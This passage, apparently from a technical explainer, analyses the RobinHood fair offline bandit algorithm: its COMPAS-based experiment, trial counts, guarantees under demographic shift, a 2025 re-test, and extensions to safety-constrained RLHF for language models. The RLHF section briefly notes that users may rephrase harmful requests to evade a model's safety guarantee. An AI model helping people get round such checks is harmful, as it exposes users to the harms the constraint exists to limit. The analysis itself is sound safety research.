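*Predicting Crime*, a worked analysis of the same data, identifies this score as the output of COMPAS. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* likewise describes decile scores as whole numbers from 1 to 10 that Northpointe's tool produces. The score does not record whether anyone reoffended. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that reporters established that separately, from criminal records, and for most of the analysis defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years. The policies in the 2019 experiment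 were therefore learning to reproduce the risk scores that ProPublica had criticized as biased.

ProPublica compared risk scores with later arrests for 7,214 defendants, treating a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. The prediction was wrong for 2,498 of them, or 35%. A policy that reproduced the scores perfectly would make the same errors and still earn the highest possible reward in the RobinHood experiment.

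Using the decile score as the label, rather than rearrest, also made the constraint harder to satisfy, because a fair policy had to depart further from the labels. In ProPublica's figures, 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants scored 5 or more, a gap of 24 points. The shares who were arrested again were 51% and 39%, a gap of 12. If the experiment divided the scores at the same point, a policy that predicted them perfectly would far exceed the 10-point limit, while one that predicted rearrest perfectly would exceed it only slightly. The experiment still tests fairness, because the gap in classification rates doesn't depend on the label, but its rewards don't measure how well RobinHood predicts crime. Giguere's dissertation later used the ProPublica data with actual reoffending as the label.

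### Online fair bandits

Most earlier fair bandit algorithms learn by trying actions, so Metevier and colleagues also compared RobinHood with one such framework, which Roth and co-authors (2016) modeled on John Rawls's idea of fair equality of opportunity. The framework belongs to the same line of work as Joseph and colleagues' fair lender.

An online algorithm needs the result of whatever action it tries, which the German credit records do not directly provide. Metevier and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model (Gaussian process regression) to the loan data and used its predictions as rewards. The online algorithms processed the training applicants one at a time in random order, while RobinHood received the same applicants as a batch. They then held all the policies fixed and tested them on the remaining applicants. Metevier and colleagues also had to correct the public code for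 the online method, which gave the algorithm the reward of every action in each round instead of only the chosen one.

Over 50 trials with the disparate impact constraint, RobinHood kept its failure rate within 5% and returned policies once it had a reasonable amount of data. Metevier and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is "not entirely fair", because RobinHood was designed for offline learning. The comparison was also unfair to the online algorithms, because it tested them on the ratio of approval rates, while they were designed to guarantee fairness to individual applicants.

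### The number of trials

The evaluation had too few trials to verify the 5% limit, although NeurIPS (2019), in its summary of the reviews, reports a clear consensus on the paper and calls the empirical evaluation solid. If an algorithm has no failures in 30 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. With no failures in 50 trials, it could be as high as 5.8%. Ruling out a rate above 5% takes 59 trials without a failure, and more if any trial fails.

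This matters because RobinHood did not use Hoeffding's inequality throughout, with which Theorem 1 guarantees the limit for independent records. With Student's t or the bootstrap, the guarantee is approximate, and experiments are needed to show how good the approximation is.

The trials also reused the same few data sets, and the records set aside for checking gave only an estimate of each policy's true gap. The loan experiments set aside 600 records. Even with 300 men and 300 women, and approval rates near 50%, the standard error of the gap would be about 4 percentage points. An error of that size could easily put a policy with a true gap of 21 or 25 points on the wrong side of the 23-point limit.

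## What Giguere and others built and found, 2020 to 2026

Theorem 1's fairness guarantee applies only to the population that produced the records, but a bank will use its policy on next year's applicants. Giguere took up this problem in the May 2021 dissertation, along with the need for users to define for themselves what an algorithm must not do.

Harm means something different for an insulin pump, a self-driving car and a loan, so an algorithm with one built-in definition has few uses. Many people who apply machine learning are not experts in it, and Giguere judged existing methods by how much they require of such users. With hard constraints, the user has to work out which settings of a neural network's many weights are safe. Chance-constrained programming, a branch of optimization that also limits the probability of a violation, normally requires the exact distribution of the applicants'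 features. Multi-objective methods produce a range of compromises between profit and fairness, and the user has to pick one.

Users of a Seldonian algorithm supply only a measure of unfairness, g, and a limit, δ, on the probability that the result is unfair. The first Seldonian algorithms could handle a gap between two groups only through workarounds that waste data, such as pairing random men with random women and averaging the differences. These workarounds fail for treatment equality, which compares the ratio of false negatives to false positives between groups, because it requires dividing averages, two for each group. RobinHood lets users type g as a formula, which can express treatment equality.

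Giguere concedes that the approach has drawbacks besides the single candidate and the NSFs. The held-out test leaves less data for training, and the designer has to prove a guarantee for definitions that nobody has written yet. Giguere still considers these algorithms more practical for safety-critical work, especially for users who are not machine-learning experts.

### When the population changes

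Giguere calls the existing guarantees "extremely brittle" because any change in the population after training voids them. In a demographic shift, the shares of certain groups change but the people within each group stay the same. In this invented example, the policy never changes, and only the share of rural applicants rises:

| | Men approved | Women approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban applicants | 70% | 70% | 0 points |
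| Rural applicants | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Everyone, if 20% are rural | 68% | 64% | 4 points |
| Everyone, if 70% are rural | 63% | 49% | 14 points |

If the limit is 10 points, the policy is fair in the first population and unfair in the second. A change in the share of women would not have made the policy unfair, because each approval rate is an average within one sex.

Giguere, Metevier and four co-authors published a remedy, *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2022. The remedy changes how the algorithm computes the upper bound and leaves the two-step design alone. If the bank knows the future proportions, it can weight each record:

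weight = group's future share / group's share in the records

An urban record then counts 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 times, and a rural one 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 times. The weighted approval rate for women in the old records is 0.8 × 0.375 × 70% + 0.2 × 3.5 × 40% = 49%, which is their rate after the change. Importance sampling works the same way, but uses action probabilities instead of population shares.

It also has the same drawback. A weighted approval can range from 0 to 3.5 instead of 0 to 1, so Hoeffding's margin becomes 3.5 times as wide. The bank would need about 12 times as many people to bring the margin back to its old width.

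If the bank knows only a range for each proportion, the bound has to hold for the worst mix within those ranges. With a rural share between 20% and 40%, the true gap could reach 8 points, and the policy could pass with enough data. If the share might reach 70%, the policy should fail.

The dissertation's experiments trained classifiers on student records. The constraints required fairness between male and female students, and the racial mix changed after training. Under all five fairness definitions, the new algorithms' guarantees held after the change, while those of standard Seldonian algorithms did not. The new algorithms were less accurate and generally needed more data, although for demographic parity the quasi-Seldonian version needed about as much as a standard one. If the algorithms learned from logged decisions instead, the group weights would multiply importance weights that may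 already be large, so the algorithms would probably need even more data.

Reweighting does not help if the people within a group change, for instance if a factory closes and rural applicants become poorer. For such cases, Giguere developed bounds that require the user to state only how far the future population may be from the old one, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. These guarantees also held in experiments, even when Giguere chose changes intended to break them, but they too reduced accuracy and required more data.

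Choosing the divergence to enter is the hard part for the user. The rise from 20% to 70% rural has a divergence of 0.53 or 0.58, depending on the direction of the comparison. But if a bank enters 0.58, the bound also allows for every other change of that size, so the policy may fail because of changes that would never happen.

Other researchers extended the framework. Weber, Metevier and co-authors (2022) addressed delayed effects, such as whether a loan leaves the borrower better off years later. The Seldonian Toolkit (2023) is an open-source implementation of the two-step design and the typed constraints.

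### The 2025 re-test

In October 2025, Yihong Guo and four colleagues at Johns Hopkins University published *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits*, which compares RobinHood with their own method. They object to RobinHood's black-box search and argue that requiring a high-probability guarantee makes the algorithm too conservative.

Their method uses Lagrange multipliers, like the baseline that a NeurIPS reviewer requested in 2019. It improves the policy in small steps that raise the expected reward. Whenever the gap in average reward between two groups exceeds ε, the rewards of the worse-off group count for more in the next step. To estimate rewards, the method first predicts the reward of each action with a model, then uses importance sampling to correct the prediction with the recorded rewards.

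Guo and colleagues turned three classification data sets into bandit problems, with a reward of 1 for choosing the correct label and 0 otherwise. The largest difference between RobinHood and the new method came from data on 1,876 people, where the four actions were guesses about how recently someone had used a drug. The constraint limited the gap between two education groups to 0.03. With records from a policy that chose at random, RobinHood's reward was 0.137 and the new method's was 0.521.

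RobinHood earned 0.137, which is worse than random choice. Random choice earned about 0.25 in both groups, with a gap of only 0.006. Caution alone therefore doesn't explain RobinHood's result, since a very cautious algorithm could have chosen at random and earned more.

The scoring rule may be part of the explanation. As Guo and colleagues describe it, a policy whose upper bound exceeds the limit gets a score of minus that bound, whatever its reward. Rewards that are nearly always 0 vary little, so their confidence intervals are narrow. Suppose RobinHood used Student's t with δ = 0.05 and all 1,313 training records, split evenly between the groups. The bound on the gap would be at least 0.066 for random choice, but could be as low as 0.036 for a policy that earned 0.137. Both bounds exceed the limit of 0.03, so the policy that is usually wrong would score higher. This would be a flaw in candidate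 selection, but RobinHood's held-out test should reject most such policies and return NSF.

The re-test probably did not include that step. Guo and colleagues describe the scoring and the CMA-ES search but mention neither a held-out test nor NSF. In one setting on an income data set, the limit on the gap between men and women was 0.07, but RobinHood's gap averaged 0.095 over 30 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.011. Most of those runs must have exceeded the limit, although with δ at 5%, RobinHood should return such a policy in at most 5% of runs.

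The drug data suggest the same thing. Relaxing the limit from 0.03 to 0.05 raised RobinHood's reward from 0.137 to 0.501. Under the assumptions above, any policy that earned 0.5 would have a bound of at least 0.13, so RobinHood should have returned NSF. The increase is also evidence against the scoring explanation, under which rewards would be low at 0.05 too. Guo and colleagues have published their code, which should show what their version did.

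Their own method has no comparable fairness guarantee. Their theorem is about whether the search converges. In their main comparison, its average gap exceeded ε in six of the 15 settings, and RobinHood's did in five. The rewards on the income data were also much closer. In a typical case, RobinHood earned 0.757 and the new method earned 0.801. On the drug data, with gender groups and a limit of 0.05, RobinHood earned 0.509 and the new method earned 0.479, but RobinHood's average gap of 0.060 was over the limit.

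RobinHood's gaps between racial groups are identical at limits of 0.03 and 0.05, down to the standard deviations, although its rewards differ, so some of the figures may contain a copying error. The re-test is good evidence that a Lagrangian search can earn more reward than the version of RobinHood it tested, but poor evidence of how much reward RobinHood gives up for its guarantee.

Their criticism that black-box search scales badly is stronger. Guo and colleagues also used 320,120 records of prescription reminders, with 1,578 features per patient and 12 possible sending times. Even a policy with one weight for each feature and time would have 18,936 parameters. Standard CMA-ES keeps a matrix with an entry for every pair of parameters, or about 360 million entries here. On these data, they compared their method only with unconstrained optimization. Their method raised the pickup rate from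 73% to 79% for women and from 69% to 75% for men, while unconstrained optimization widened the gap between women and men from 4 points to 7.

### From loan policies to language models

RobinHood's guarantee does not depend on CMA-ES. In June 2025, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, including Thomas, applied the two-step design without CMA-ES in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, training language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Giguere was not an author of that paper.

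In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses. A reward model learns to predict which response they prefer, and the language model then learns to write responses with high predicted reward. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, collects separate judgments of helpfulness and harmfulness. It trains a cost model on the harmfulness judgments and tries to keep the language model's average cost at or below a threshold.

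Chittepu and colleagues added a safety test and called their method HC-RLHF. During training, which serves as candidate selection, they require

average cost + K × (standard deviation of cost) ≤ threshold

K includes twice the margin of the later safety test, as in RobinHood, and an extra allowance because each training step uses only a small batch of prompts. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the requirement, and the search uses gradients. The safety test works as in RobinHood, with a Student's t upper bound on the average cost.

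GPT-4 rated responses to 100 new prompts from two Llama models, one trained with HC-RLHF and the other with Safe RLHF. It rated the HC-RLHF model's response more helpful 55 times and the Safe RLHF model's 30 times, with 15 ties. For harmlessness, it favored the HC-RLHF model 46 times and the Safe RLHF model 29 times. The evidence for greater harmlessness is weaker than the evidence for greater helpfulness, because a difference at least that large would occur about one time in fifteen if the two models were equally harmless.

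To check the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times on the smallest model with δ = 10%, and it never returned an unsafe model. Thirty runs without a failure are just enough to rule out a failure rate above 10%, but every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment doesn't show whether the test would catch an unsafe one. They also ran each method once at each of five thresholds. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

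"Unsafe" here means that the average score from the learned cost model is too high. If that model gives low scores to some harmful responses, the guarantee does not cover the harm. The average can also be low when a few very harmful responses are mixed with many harmless ones.

The threshold is hard to interpret. Safe RLHF trains its cost model with extra terms that push costs up for harmful responses and down for harmless ones. HC-RLHF leaves out these terms and learns only from the difference in cost between two responses. If 5 were added to every cost, the costs would fit the human judgments equally well, but a passing model could fail. So a threshold of 0 has no fixed meaning until someone examines responses with costs near 0.

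The guarantee also assumes that prompts after release resemble those in the data. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection. This would be another case of a changing population, with some users causing the change deliberately.

### A guarantee on average

A Seldonian algorithm can only accept or reject its candidate. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) instead adjust a risky policy until its expected harm is acceptable. The user supplies a policy known to be safe, a new policy, a measure of the harm from each decision, and a limit α on the average harm.

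The method caps each action's probability under the new policy at a multiple of its probability under the safe policy, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the safe policy approves an applicant with probability 0.2 and the new one with probability 0.6. A cap of 1.5 times lowers the 0.6 to 0.3 and leaves the new policy's 0.4 for refusal unchanged. Rescaling then gives an approval probability of 0.43. A low enough cap produces the safe policy, and a high enough one leaves the new policy unchanged.

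The method starts with a low cap and raises it as long as the estimated average harm stays within α. The estimate uses importance sampling to reweight the recorded decisions and adds an allowance for the next, unseen case. If no higher cap is acceptable, the user keeps the safe policy, whereas RobinHood would return NSF.

Prinster and colleagues contrast their limit on expected harm with the Seldonian limit on the probability of an unsafe policy, and conclude that neither is always stronger. Suppose a hundred banks each want to cause harm in no more than 5% of decisions. If half the banks had harm rates of 1% and half had 9%, the average would be 5%, which satisfies the guarantee on expected harm even though half the banks exceed the limit. A Seldonian algorithm with δ = 0.05 would allow only about five banks to exceed 5%, but would not limit the harm rates of those five. If they caused harm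 in every decision and the other 95 had rates of exactly 5%, the average would be 9.75%.

Limiting average error usually takes less caution than guaranteeing a limit with high probability. In one experiment, Prinster and colleagues used a related method that also limits average error to filter false claims out of a language model's medical answers. This method kept at least as many true claims as one with a high-probability guarantee, and often many more, while holding the share of false claims within the target.

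Conformal policy control is also approximate. The formal limit is slightly above α, by an amount that depends on how much a single record can change the cap, and the software estimates weights that would take too long to compute exactly. The method also needs a safe policy to start from, which a bank with a history of unfair lending may not have. It limits the average of harms measured one decision at a time. An absolute gap or a ratio between two groups' approval rates is not such an average, so the published method cannot directly enforce most of the fairness definitions that RobinHood accepts.
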